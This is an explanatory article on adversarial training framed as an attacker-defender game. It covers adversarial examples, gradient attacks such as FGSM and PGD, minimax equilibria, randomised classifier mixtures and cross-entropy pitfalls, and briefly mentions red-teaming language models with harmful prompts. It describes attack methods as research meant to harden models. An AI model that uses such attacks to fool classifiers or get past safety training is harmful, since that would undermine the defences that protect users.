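# Adversarial training as a game, and what it guarantees when the attacker is only partly opposed

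## What is adversarial training, and what game does it set up?

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. The developer attacks the model during training, trains it to give the right answer on the inputs that fooled it, then attacks the new version and repeats the process. Early work on the method focused on image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Developers now also use it on language models, where an attack is usually a prompt meant to draw out a harmful answer.

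In adversarial training, a defender chooses the model and an attacker chooses the attack. This is a game in the game-theoretic sense because how well each side does depends on both choices. Game theory can be used to calculate the most that the defender could lose. The best-known results assume that the attacker wants exactly what hurts the defender. Many real attackers want something else, such as a better price for their goods, and it is not obvious how much of the theory applies to them.

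### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the weakness in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They changed a deep network's answer about a picture by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and called such pictures adversarial examples. To make one, they started from a picture that the network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would produce that label. In one set of demonstrations, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the problem with a photograph of a panda that the network labels correctly and a near-identical copy that it labels wrongly.

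Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. In a test on handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise that the digits were hardly readable, and the network still got 51% right. It got none of the adversarial examples right, although the adversarial changes had only a small fraction of the noise's strength. So a good score on ordinary or even noisy pictures is poor evidence of how a network will do against someone looking for its mistakes.

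Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation. Suppose a model adds up $n$ inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size $m$. An attacker who nudges every input by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, always in the direction that its weight favours, shifts the total by $\varepsilon m n$. A picture has thousands of pixels, so thousands of invisible nudges can add up to one large push. The explanation also suggested a cheap attack. Let the loss $L$ be the number that the defender wants to keep small. The attacker computes how $L$ responds to each pixel and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises it:

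$$x_{\text{attacked}} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

One network misclassified 89.4% of the digits that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked in this way. They then trained a network of the same kind on a mixture of clean and attacked digits, generating new attacks against the current version throughout training, and its error rate on attacked digits fell to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. They wrote that the procedure could be seen as "learning to play an adversarial game".

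The 17.9% error rate is for only one attack, though. The procedure doesn't rule out a cleverer attack that causes many more errors.

### The attack set and the min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from the other end. They first wrote down the guarantee that they wanted and then looked for training that would deliver it. The guarantee needs an attack set $S$, meaning the changes to an input that the attacker is able to make. For pictures they mostly used the set of changes that move no pixel by more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$. The defender then looks for the model that solves

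$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In the formula, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for a picture, $y$ for its correct label and $\delta$ for a change to the picture. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The inner maximum finds the allowed change that gives the model the highest loss on that picture. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ averages this highest loss over all the pictures that might turn up. The outer minimum finds the parameters that make the average smallest.

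This objective uses each picture's maximum loss over $S$. If that maximum is small, no change in $S$ fools the model on that picture, whatever method an attacker uses to find one. A low error rate against a known attack does not guarantee this. The guarantee covers only changes in $S$. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, point out that a defence tailored to one type of change typically guarantees nothing about others, and at times makes the model more vulnerable to them.

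The promise also depends on finding the true maximum, which nobody knows how to compute for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it inside a loop:

1. Take a batch of training pictures with their correct labels.
2. Attack each picture. Start from a random change in $S$, compute how the loss responds to each pixel, and shift every pixel by a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the total change now exceeds the limit, pull it back to the nearest allowed one. Repeat several times.
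3. Update the parameters in the ordinary way, so as to lower the loss on the attacked pictures.
4. Take the next batch and attack the updated model afresh.

Step 2 is called projected gradient ascent. "Gradient ascent" refers to the climb towards higher loss, and "projected" refers to the pulling back. Most papers use the name "projected gradient descent", or PGD, for the same procedure with the sign of the loss reversed. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel move by up to 8 of its 256 brightness levels and took seven steps of 2 levels each.

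It is not obvious that step 3 makes progress, since the attacker will respond to the new parameters with a new attack. The justification is Danskin's theorem, which shows that, for a smooth loss, the update that lowers the loss at the worst attack also lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks are not smooth in the required sense, and the loop finds only approximate worst attacks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge both points and rely on experiments, in which the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

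The quality of the attack in step 2 matters a great deal. When they trained with the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues and a large $\varepsilon$, the network learned to cope with that attack but showed no robustness against the multi-step one. When they trained with the multi-step attack instead, their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of untouched pictures correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. A network of the same design reached 95.2% on untouched pictures after ordinary training. These figures are from 2017, but they show the usual trade-off, in which the defender gives up some accuracy on untouched pictures for a partial defence.

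### The players and their payoffs

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, describe the standard way of reading the objective as a game. A defender chooses the parameters $\theta$, and an attacker chooses a change $\delta$ from the attack set for each input. The error rate under attack is both the defender's loss, which the defender tries to minimize, and the attacker's utility, which the attacker tries to maximize. Training itself has to use a smooth surrogate loss such as cross-entropy, because the error rate has no useful gradient.

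In a zero-sum game, the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, so the two players are strictly opposed. The formula also shows the order of play. The maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker sees the finished model before choosing.

Tramèr and Boneh study an artificial task in which every input has one strong feature, which usually matches the label, and many weak features, each only slightly correlated with the label. A tiny change to every feature cannot fool a classifier that uses only the strong feature, but a large change to that feature can. A classifier that adds up the weak features withstands a large change to any one feature, but tiny changes to all of them together change its prediction. Averaging the two classifiers may not help, because the combination may resist neither kind of attack.

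Call the two attacks B and C, and idealise a little. Classifier $F_B$ is immune to attack B and always falls to C. Classifier $F_C$ is immune to C and always falls to B. The defender's losses are then:

| | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|
| Defender runs $F_B$ | 0 | 1 |
| Defender runs $F_C$ | 1 | 0 |

A best response is the choice that serves a player best, given what the other player does. Against $F_B$, the attacker's best response is C. The defender's best response to C is $F_C$, the attacker's best response to $F_C$ is B, and the defender's best response to B is $F_B$ again, so the two can repeat this cycle forever. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, and no cell of this table is one. The same problem arises beyond toy examples. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial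 attacks*, model attack and defence as a zero-sum game with infinitely many choices, and prove that it has no Nash equilibrium when the classifier and attacker are both deterministic.

The defender can do better with a randomised strategy (also called a mixed strategy), which is a probability distribution over choices. Suppose the defender runs $F_B$ with probability $p$ and $F_C$ otherwise, drawing afresh for each input. The attacker knows $p$, perhaps from long observation, but has to commit to an attack without knowing the draw. Attack B succeeds when the draw is $F_C$, which happens with probability $1-p$. Attack C succeeds with probability $p$. A sensible attacker picks the attack more likely to succeed, so the defender's loss is $\max(p,\,1-p)$.

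At $p = 0.8$ the attacker uses C and wins 80% of the time. At $p = 1/2$ both attacks win half the time, and moving away from $1/2$ makes one of them more successful. So $p = 1/2$ is the defender's worst-case strategy, the one that minimises the largest possible loss. That minimised loss is the value of the game, $v$, which here is $1/2$. Without randomising, the defender could not guarantee a loss below 1.

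The attacker can randomise as well. If the attacker uses B with probability $q$, the expected loss is

$$q(1-p) + (1-q)\,p$$

Put $q = 1/2$ into this and it comes to $1/2$ whatever the defender does. Put $p = 1/2$ into it and it comes to $1/2$ whatever the attacker does. Neither player can gain by moving away from one half, so the pair $p = q = 1/2$ is a Nash equilibrium. (In any game with finitely many choices, randomising is enough to secure one.)

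Nash equilibrium is the natural notion when the players choose at the same time. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds after seeing the commitment. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes a working example at Los Angeles airport, where software drew up randomised schedules for police checkpoints and dog patrols. The model assumes that an attacker can watch for weeks and learn how often the police cover each terminal, but still not know where they will be on a given morning. In the two-classifier game, the attacker likewise sees the defender's commitment to $p$ but not which classifier is drawn. Korzhyk and colleagues note that the simultaneous and Stackelberg versions of a finite zero-sum game have the same solution, which is why both gave $1/2$ above.

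The attacker's information matters more than the order of moves. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it, produces a single network that the attacker may inspect, so the defender has no hidden random draw. In the table, this would be a defender who announces $F_B$ or $F_C$ and loses every time.

The value depends on the options each side has. A third classifier immune to both attacks would lower it to 0. Similarly, when Mądry and colleagues enlarged the network in practice while holding the attack set fixed, training could reach a lower loss, because a larger network can draw more complicated boundaries between classes. But more options do not always help. Tramèr and Boneh prove that on their artificial task, with suitable sizes for the two attacks, no classifier can get its error rate, averaged over the two, below $1/2$, which a classifier that gives the same answer to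 every input already achieves.

### Attackers who are only partly opposed

So far, the attacker has received full credit for any mistake. We can describe other attackers by their utility $u(y, \hat{y})$ when the correct label is $y$ and the model outputs $\hat{y}$. For a strictly opposed attacker, $u$ is 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for the right one. A partly opposed attacker gains from only some of the defender's losses, or gains more from some than from others.

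*Adversaries with Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) gives the example of an online marketplace that uses a classifier to grade goods as low, medium or high quality. The marketplace suffers the same loss whether the classifier misgrades a medium item as low or as high. But a seller will doctor a photograph to get the higher grade and has no reason to doctor one to get the lower, even where the classifier could easily be fooled into giving it.

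In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) train one language model to attack another. They want the defending model to help with ordinary requests and to answer harmful ones with safe, related information. If an attack makes the defender produce gibberish, it has failed with either kind of request, so in a zero-sum game the attacker would get the full reward. But gibberish is no more useful than a refusal to a user who wants working instructions for something dangerous.

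Attackers can also care about things that aren't part of the defender's loss. In counter-terrorism, for example, Korzhyk and colleagues mention the cost of mounting an attack and the propaganda value of a target.

The value $v$ is an upper limit on the loss whatever the attacker's aims, because the worst-case strategy keeps the loss at or below $v$ against every attack in the set, including whichever one the seller prefers. The attacker's aims do affect whether that limit is worth the accuracy given up for it. Ehrenberg and colleagues show that adversarial training amounts to preparing for the worst of all possible utilities, which lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, an adversarially trained network classified 79.8% of unaltered pictures correctly, against 93.1% for an ordinary one. A defender facing sellers who only ever push grades upwards gives up some of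 this accuracy to guard against attacks that nobody has a motive to make.

Predictions about behaviour are more fragile than the worst-case limit because they depend on what the attacker wants. In a Nash equilibrium, the attacker's strategy is a best response to the defender's, so if the attacker's utility changes, the old pair of strategies may no longer be an equilibrium. The defender may then have a better strategy than the worst-case one.

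For language models, the attacker's aims affect training itself, because the developer has to give the simulated attacker a reward. Paulus and colleagues argue that a zero-sum reward makes the attacker's task too easy, because it can win just by getting the defender to produce gibberish. They say training then does not get near the equilibrium, and the resulting defender is not robust. If they are right, the limit $v$ can't be relied on either, because it assumes a search for the worst attack in the whole set. An attacker that can win with gibberish has little incentive to keep searching for the prompts that a real user would try.

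## What is guaranteed when attacker and defender are strictly opposed?

### Von Neumann's minimax theorem

The worst-case limit $v$ holds whatever the attacker wants. When the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, game theory offers more than this limit, thanks to a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. Take a zero-sum game in which each player has finitely many choices. The defender makes choice $i$ with probability $p_i$, the attacker makes choice $j$ with probability $q_j$, and $L_{ij}$ is the defender's loss when those two choices meet. The expected loss is $L(p,q) = \sum_{i,j} p_i q_j L_{ij}$, and von Neumann proved that

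$$\min_{p}\,\max_{q}\, L(p,q) \;=\; \max_{q}\,\min_{p}\, L(p,q) \;=\; v$$

In the expression on the left, the defender commits to $p$ and the attacker responds. In the middle one, the attacker commits to $q$ and the defender responds. Responding is never worse than committing, so the middle expression is at most the left one in any game. In the earlier game with classifiers $F_B$ and $F_C$, the middle expression would be 0 and the left one 1 if neither player could randomise. The theorem shows that the two expressions are equal in every finite zero-sum game when both players can randomise.

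The $p$ that reaches the minimum on the left is the defender's worst-case strategy, which limits the loss to $v$ against every permitted attack. The attacker has a strategy that keeps the loss at or above $v$, so no other $p$ can guarantee a smaller loss.

A game can have several equilibria, but in a zero-sum game the defender need not guess which one the attacker has in mind. Suppose $(p,q)$ and $(p',q')$ are both equilibria. Strategy $p$ holds the loss to at most $v$ against every attacker strategy, including $q'$, and $q'$ secures a loss of at least $v$ against every defender strategy, including $p$. So $L(p,q') = v$, neither player can gain by switching strategies, and $(p,q')$ is an equilibrium too. Other games can lack this property. For example, when two drivers meet on a narrow road, it is an equilibrium for both to keep left and another for both to keep right, but they crash if one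 keeps left and the other keeps right.

The limit applies to an average over inputs and random draws, and to one attempt per input. If an attacker could submit the same picture ten times to the even mixture of $F_B$ and $F_C$, with a fresh draw each time, at least one attempt would succeed with probability $1 - 2^{-10}$, or 99.9%. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that $v$ is small.

### Infinitely many classifiers and attacks

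A network's parameters can take infinitely many values, and so can a change to a picture. Von Neumann's theorem doesn't cover games like this, and some infinite games have no value. In one such game, each player names a whole number and the larger number wins. Randomising doesn't protect the player who commits first, because whatever distribution they choose, the other can name a number large enough to win almost every time.

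Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, showed that the game between classifiers and attacks is better behaved. They begin with an example that can be checked by hand. Half of the data lies at 0 on a line and has the label $-1$. A quarter lies at $-1$ and a quarter at $+1$, both with the label $+1$. The attacker can move any point by at most 1.

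The defender has two classifiers, and each answers with the sign of its function. The first, $f_1(x) = -x - 1/2$, answers $+1$ to the left of $-1/2$, and the second, $f_2(x) = x - 1/2$, answers $+1$ to the right of $1/2$. The table gives the probability of a mistake on each group of points, before and after the best attack.

| Points | $f_1$, clean | $f_1$, attacked | $f_2$, clean | $f_2$, attacked | Even mixture, clean | Even mixture, attacked |
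|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 0, label $-1$ (half) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| At $-1$, label $+1$ (quarter) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| At $+1$, label $+1$ (quarter) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| **Error rate** | **1/4** | **1** | **1/4** | **1** | **1/4** | **3/4** |

On clean data, $f_1$ misclassifies only the points at $+1$. An attacker can push the points at 0 to $-1$, where $f_1$ outputs $+1$, and the points at $-1$ to 0, where it outputs $-1$. The points at $+1$ are misclassified without an attack, so $f_1$ now misclassifies every point. Classifier $f_2$ is the mirror image of $f_1$.

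Now suppose the defender draws $f_1$ or $f_2$ with equal probability for each input. The attacker can still fool both classifiers on the points at $-1$ and $+1$ by moving them to 0, where both answer $-1$. For the points at 0, no position makes both classifiers answer $+1$. Pushing these points left fools only $f_1$ and pushing them right fools only $f_2$, so either attack works half the time. The error rate under attack is therefore $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot 1 = \tfrac34$.

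The attacker has to randomise as well. An attacker who always pushes the points at 0 to the right achieves an error rate of $3/4$ against the even mixture, but a defender who knows this can run $f_1$ every time, classify those points correctly and cut the error rate to $1/2$. If the attacker flips a coin to choose the direction for each point at 0, then $f_1$, $f_2$ and every mixture of them have an error rate of $3/4$. When the attacker does this and the defender uses the even mixture, neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

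### Attacks as shifted data

For the general result, Meunier and colleagues describe an attack by its effect on the whole data distribution. The attacker turns the distribution $P$ of clean labelled examples into another distribution $Q$ by moving each example a distance of at most $\varepsilon$ without changing its label. The attacker may also split an example, sending half of its probability one way and half the other, which corresponds to the coin flip above. The set of all distributions the attacker can reach is $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)$.

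Optimal transport studies how to turn one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty, given a penalty for each move. Suppose the penalty is zero for moves of distance up to $\varepsilon$ that keep the label, and infinite for all other moves. Then $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)$ is exactly the set of distributions that the attacker can reach from $P$ with zero total penalty. Choosing a model to do well on the worst distribution in such a set is called distributionally robust optimisation. Meunier and colleagues note that earlier work of this kind limited the average distance moved, so an attacker could move a few points a long way by moving others less. Their penalty limits how far each point can move, as ordinary adversarial training does.

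The defender chooses a distribution $\mu$ over classifiers $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the loss on a single example. Meunier and colleagues' main theorem is that the order of play makes no difference:

$$\inf_{\mu}\;\max_{Q \in \mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta,(x,y))\big] \;=\; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)}\;\inf_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta,(x,y))\big]$$

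They also prove that, once the defender has committed to $\mu$, an attacker who randomises can do no more damage than one who moves each point to its single worst position. The attacker therefore needs to randomise only when it commits before the defender.

The theorem assumes that the loss is nonnegative, bounded above, and upper semi-continuous in the input, which means that wherever the loss jumps, it takes the higher value at the jump. The error rate meets these conditions if the network's output varies continuously with the input and an input exactly on the boundary between two classes counts as a mistake. Cross-entropy, the usual surrogate loss, has no upper bound, so the theorem applies to it only if something else bounds it.

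The proof uses Fan's minimax theorem, which extends von Neumann's to many infinite games. The expected loss is linear in $\mu$ and in $Q$, as it was in $p$ and $q$. The attacker's set $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)$ is also compact, and Fan's theorem needs compactness for only one player. Compactness means, roughly, that a sequence of permitted attacks can't go off to infinity, as the players' numbers could in the naming game, and that any limit it approaches is also a permitted attack.

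A best attack always exists because the attacker's set is compact, so the formula has "max" for the attacker. For the defender, it has only "inf", a level that the loss can approach but may never reach. For example, the loss might keep falling as the boundary moves closer to some attacked example, but that example is misclassified if the boundary touches it, so no boundary is best. Meunier and colleagues therefore guarantee only approximate equilibria in general. For any $\eta > 0$, the defender has a mixture whose worst-case loss is within $\eta$ of the value.

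If the defender can reach the infimum, an exact equilibrium exists. The defender can reach it when mixing a finite list of classifiers, or when the set of parameters is compact and the loss takes the lower value at any jump as the parameters vary. The error rate generally fails the condition on jumps, because it counts an input exactly on the decision boundary as a mistake. But a defender who can get within a millionth of $v$ loses little by not reaching it.

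### Why other results seem to disagree

In the three-point example, the value is $3/4$ only if the defender is restricted to $f_1$ and $f_2$. A classifier that outputs $-1$ for every input has an error rate of $1/2$, and no attack can raise it. The attacker can guarantee an error rate of $1/2$ by moving all the points at $-1$ and $+1$ to 0, where the two labels are then equally common. So if the defender may use any classifier, the value is $1/2$, and the game has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

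This does not contradict the theorem of Pinot and colleagues that deterministic players have no equilibrium, because their theorem assumes that the attacker is penalized for attacking. The penalty is a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 times either the share of points moved or the average distance moved. They accept that without any penalty there can be what they call a trivial equilibrium, in which the attacker moves every point as far as possible towards the boundary even when this changes no answers.

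In the three-point example, no attack achieves anything against the classifier that always answers $-1$, so an attacker who is penalized for moving points leaves the data alone. The defender's best response to untouched data is a classifier that answers $-1$ near 0 and $+1$ further out, which makes no mistakes. The attacker can then make that classifier wrong about every point by moving the outer points to 0 and the points at 0 outwards, which gains more than the penalty takes away. The defender can respond by swapping the two answers, and the two keep responding to each other in this way. Pinot and colleagues prove their theorem for data spread over the whole space, but the mechanism is the same. An attacker who is penalized for every move moves only points that will end up misclassified, and this always leaves the defender something to correct.

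They conclude that adversarial training can never achieve a perfect defence, since a different attack becomes best after each round. That conclusion also depends on the penalty. The penalty also means that attacker and defender are not quite strictly opposed, because the defender's error rate is no lower when the attacker has to work harder.

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, drop the penalty and do find a deterministic equilibrium. They study linear classifiers with two classes, where each feature of an input has average value $\mu_i$ for one class and $-\mu_i$ for the other. They call a feature non-robust if $|\mu_i| \le \varepsilon$, because the attacker can then shift it enough to erase the average difference between the classes. The equilibrium classifier puts no weight on non-robust features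 and is the same in every equilibrium of the game, but ordinary adversarial training may never converge to it.

Their loss is also convex in the classifier's parameters, meaning that the loss at the average of two parameter settings is never more than the average of their losses. Meunier and colleagues prove that if such a loss is bounded, the defender doesn't need to randomise, because a single classifier with the average parameters of a mixture does at least as well as the mixture. This is little help for deep networks, whose loss is not convex in their parameters. Meunier and colleagues also cite proofs that no convex loss is a good substitute for the error rate under attack.

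Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, reach an equilibrium by giving the defender far fewer choices. The classifier is fixed, has two classes, and is right about every clean input by definition. The attacker and the defender each add a shift of length at most $\varepsilon$ to the input at the same time, and the attacker wins if the combined shift changes the classifier's answer. The attacker can choose a different shift for each input, but the defender has to use the same shift for all of them or draw one at random without looking at the input.

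Pal and Vidal also assume that the boundary is flat near every data point. The attacker's best move is then to push each point straight towards the boundary, whatever the defender does. This attack, the Fast Gradient Method, is closely related to the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. The defender can only try to shift points out of the attacker's reach. With a single flat boundary, a shift of size $s$ towards the positive side protects positive points that are at least $\varepsilon - s$ from the boundary, but protects negative points only if they are at least $\varepsilon + s$ from it. So the best shift tends to favour the side with more points near the boundary. In general, if the best shift protects a share $\phi^*$ of the data against every attack, the error rate at equilibrium is $1 - \phi^*$.

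In experiments on pairs of handwritten digits, the Fast Gradient Method cut a network's accuracy from 99.9% to 53.3%, and the defence raised it to 71.2%. Pal and Vidal call this measure approximate accuracy. They present the defence as a form of randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input before classifying it. But they point out that any single best shift does as well as a random draw from the best shifts, so the equilibrium doesn't depend on the noise. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) criticises the rule of one shift for all inputs as too strict on the defender. The result also doesn't show which classifier to train, since the defender doesn't choose one.

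### When does randomising help the defender?

If there are only two classes, the attacker faces no penalty, and the defender may use any classifier, then a deterministic classifier can do as well as any randomised one. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that a randomised classifier outputs $+1$ at $x$. For any threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, we can build a deterministic classifier that outputs $+1$ wherever $g(x) > t$.

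Take an example with the label $-1$, and let $h$ be the highest value of $g$ that the attacker can reach from it. The randomised classifier gets this example wrong with probability $h$. The threshold classifier gets it wrong if $t < h$, which also happens with probability $h$ if we draw $t$ uniformly at random. Examples with the label $+1$ work the same way, with the lowest value of $g$ in place of the highest. So the randomised classifier's error rate under attack is the average of the threshold classifiers' error rates, and at least one threshold classifier must do no worse than the randomised one.

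In the three-point example, the even mixture of $f_1$ and $f_2$ answers $+1$ with probability $1/2$ on the outer parts of the line and never in the middle. Thresholds below $1/2$ give a classifier that answers $+1$ on both outer parts and has an error rate of 1 under attack. Higher thresholds give the classifier that always answers $-1$, which has an error rate of $1/2$. The average of these two error rates is $3/4$, the same as the mixture's error rate.

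*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) aims to resolve conflicting claims about randomised classifiers. It shows when a mixture beats every classifier the defender built it from, as the even mixture beats both $f_1$ and $f_2$. It also describes a larger set of deterministic classifiers that contains one at least as good as the mixture. This larger set may not help a developer who doesn't know how to train the classifiers in it.

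Work on two-class problems with no restriction on the classifiers supports the same conclusion. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, prove that the order of play makes no difference for a wide range of surrogate losses, and that the defender can reach the best possible loss. They credit Pydi and Jog (2021) with the corresponding results for the error rate. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) derives the error-rate results from those for surrogate losses, and its best defence is a single deterministic classifier. The defender's optimum is exact in this setting, whereas Meunier and colleagues could guarantee only an approximate one for an arbitrary set of classifiers.

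The penalty changes this conclusion too. Pinot and colleagues prove that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture has a lower penalised loss, even with two classes. They take the original classifier, find the attacker's best response, and mix in a second classifier that best responds to that attack. The penalty for moving a point is the same whether or not the attack works, but against a mixture the attack works only some of the time. They keep the second classifier's probability below $\lambda$, so the penalty for an attack that fools only that classifier exceeds its expected gain. The threshold argument doesn't apply here because it ignores the penalty.

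With more than two classes, as in CIFAR-10 and most other image collections, randomising can help even when the attacker faces no penalty and the defender may use any classifier. Suppose three equally common examples, each from a different class, lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 2, and the attacker can move each by at most 1. Any two examples can then meet at the midpoint of the side that joins them. To protect an example, a deterministic classifier has to give that example's label at the midpoints of both sides that meet at its corner. It can do this for only one of the three, so its error rate under attack is at least $2/3$. A randomised classifier can give each of the two possible labels half the time at each midpoint, which reduces the error rate to $1/2$. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and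 colleagues (2025) use graph theory to analyse discrete data with several classes, and conclude that randomising can matter a great deal for such data.

A developer may still want a classifier that always gives the same answer for the same input, especially for important decisions. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows how to make one from a classifier that adds random noise to its input. The developer draws a set of noise values once and reuses them for every input. With enough draws, the deterministic classifier is very likely to have a loss under attack close to that of the original.

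### Randomised classifiers in practice

Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture of two networks on CIFAR-10. The mixture used an adversarially trained network with probability 0.8 and a second network with probability 0.2. They trained the second in the ordinary way on attacks against the first. When attacks could change each pixel by up to about 8 of the 256 brightness levels, the mixture classified 55% of pictures correctly, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. It was slightly worse on untouched pictures, at 80% compared with 83%.

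The 55% is probably too high. The first network in the mixture should be as robust as the single network in the comparison, since it had the same kind of training. If so, an attacker could target only the first network. Even if the second network then classified every picture correctly, the mixture's accuracy would be $0.8 \times 42\% + 0.2 \times 100\% = 53.6\%$. So the attack in the experiment, although Pinot and colleagues adapted it to the mixture, seems to have been weaker than this simple one.

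Other randomised defences have had similar trouble. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, report that recent work found existing mixtures of this kind more vulnerable than their designers had claimed, which casts "major doubts on their efficacy". Part of the difficulty is testing. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* notes that many earlier defences looked strong because randomness or some other feature disrupted the gradients that attacks follow. Researchers then designed attacks that got around this.

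Meunier and colleagues proposed the first algorithms for finding the best mixture when the attacker can randomise too. One of them starts with a fixed list of $K$ classifiers, all equally likely. In each round, it finds a nearly worst attack on the current mixture, measures each classifier's loss on that attack, and shifts probability away from the classifiers that did badly. If the search for attacks is accurate to within $\eta$ and no loss exceeds $M$, the best mixture found in $T$ rounds is within

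$$2\eta + \frac{2M\sqrt{K}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

of the optimum on the training data. For four classifiers and a maximum loss of 1, it takes 160,000 rounds to bring the second term down to 0.01. Each round also needs a nearly worst attack on the whole mixture. Meunier and colleagues show that finding the worst one is NP-hard in general, even for linear classifiers, which means that no known method is fast on every case. They therefore also give a version that replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation, estimated from a random sample of permitted changes.

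For CIFAR-10, Meunier and colleagues adapted these ideas to train the networks and their probabilities together. Mixtures of up to four networks beat a single adversarially trained network by a little over one percentage point under attack, with no loss of accuracy on untouched pictures. Training took about four times as long for two networks and twelve times as long for four. They reported the better of two runs for each size and wrote that the computation required made it hard to draw precise conclusions. The gain, reported in 2021, is weak evidence for randomised defences and far smaller than the 13 points Pinot and colleagues had reported a year earlier.

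Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* that the bound for a fixed list of classifiers doesn't carry over to this joint training. Their algorithm also updates both the networks and their probabilities, and has the attacker draw changes at random, favouring those that do more damage. They prove that an idealised version, which moves continuously instead of in steps, approaches a mixed equilibrium, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ with running time $T$. The proof doesn't cover the algorithm they ran on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which takes discrete steps with a small number of networks.

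## Does adversarial training reach that equilibrium in practice?

Meunier and colleagues proved that the game has an approximate equilibrium, but a developer still has to find one. Ordinary adversarial training differs from the game in their theorem. It produces a single network, the attacker raises cross-entropy instead of the error rate, and the two players take turns improving their moves. Each of these differences can leave the defender with a weaker network than the theory guarantees, even when the attacker's goal is exactly opposed to the defender's.

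### Why cross-entropy misleads the attacker

Cross-entropy is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct label. (Most software uses the natural logarithm, which only changes the scale.) If the network answers wrongly, some other label gets at least as much probability as the correct one, so $p$ is at most $1/2$ and the cross-entropy is at least 1. If a wrong answer counts as an error of 1 and a right answer as 0, the cross-entropy is never below the error.

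An upper bound on the error is useful to the defender, because pushing it down limits how large the error can be. Robey and colleagues point out that it doesn't help the attacker. The bound can be high even when the error is 0, so an attacker can maximize it without causing any mistakes.

They illustrate this with two possible results of an attack on the same picture. With ten classes, the numbers could be as follows.

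| | Correct label | Wrong labels | Network's answer | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 0.11 | 0.09 for one, 0.10 for each of the other eight | Right | 3.18 |
| Result B | 0.49 | 0.51 for one, 0 for the other eight | Wrong | 1.03 |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses A, so the model still labels the picture correctly. The problem gets worse as the number of classes grows. With 1,000, an almost even spread has a cross-entropy of nearly 10, while B's stays close to 1.

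The example doesn't show whether an attacker could ever face this choice, but Robey and colleagues also work through a small classifier where it happens. The classifier gives an input $(x_1, x_2)$ three scores, $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$, one for each label, and picks the label with the highest score. The input is $(0,-1)$, its correct label is the first, and the attacker can move it a distance of up to 0.8. To raise the cross-entropy as far as possible, the attacker moves it to $(0,-0.2)$. The labels then have probabilities of about 38%, 31% and 31%, so the classifier is still right. A diagonal move of the same length, to about $(0.57,-0.43)$, gives 40%, 15% and 45%, so the classifier is wrong. The first move takes more probability away from the correct label but divides it between the two wrong labels, so neither becomes more likely than the correct one.

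Trained networks show the same weakness to different degrees. Xie and colleagues retested the two-network mixture of Pinot and colleagues on CIFAR-10. It classified 53.3% of pictures correctly when the attack raised cross-entropy, but 45.2% when the attack used a loss based on differences between class scores. For a single adversarially trained network, the figures were 49.7% and 48.1%. A developer who tested only with cross-entropy would have preferred the mixture, even though it is the weaker defence.
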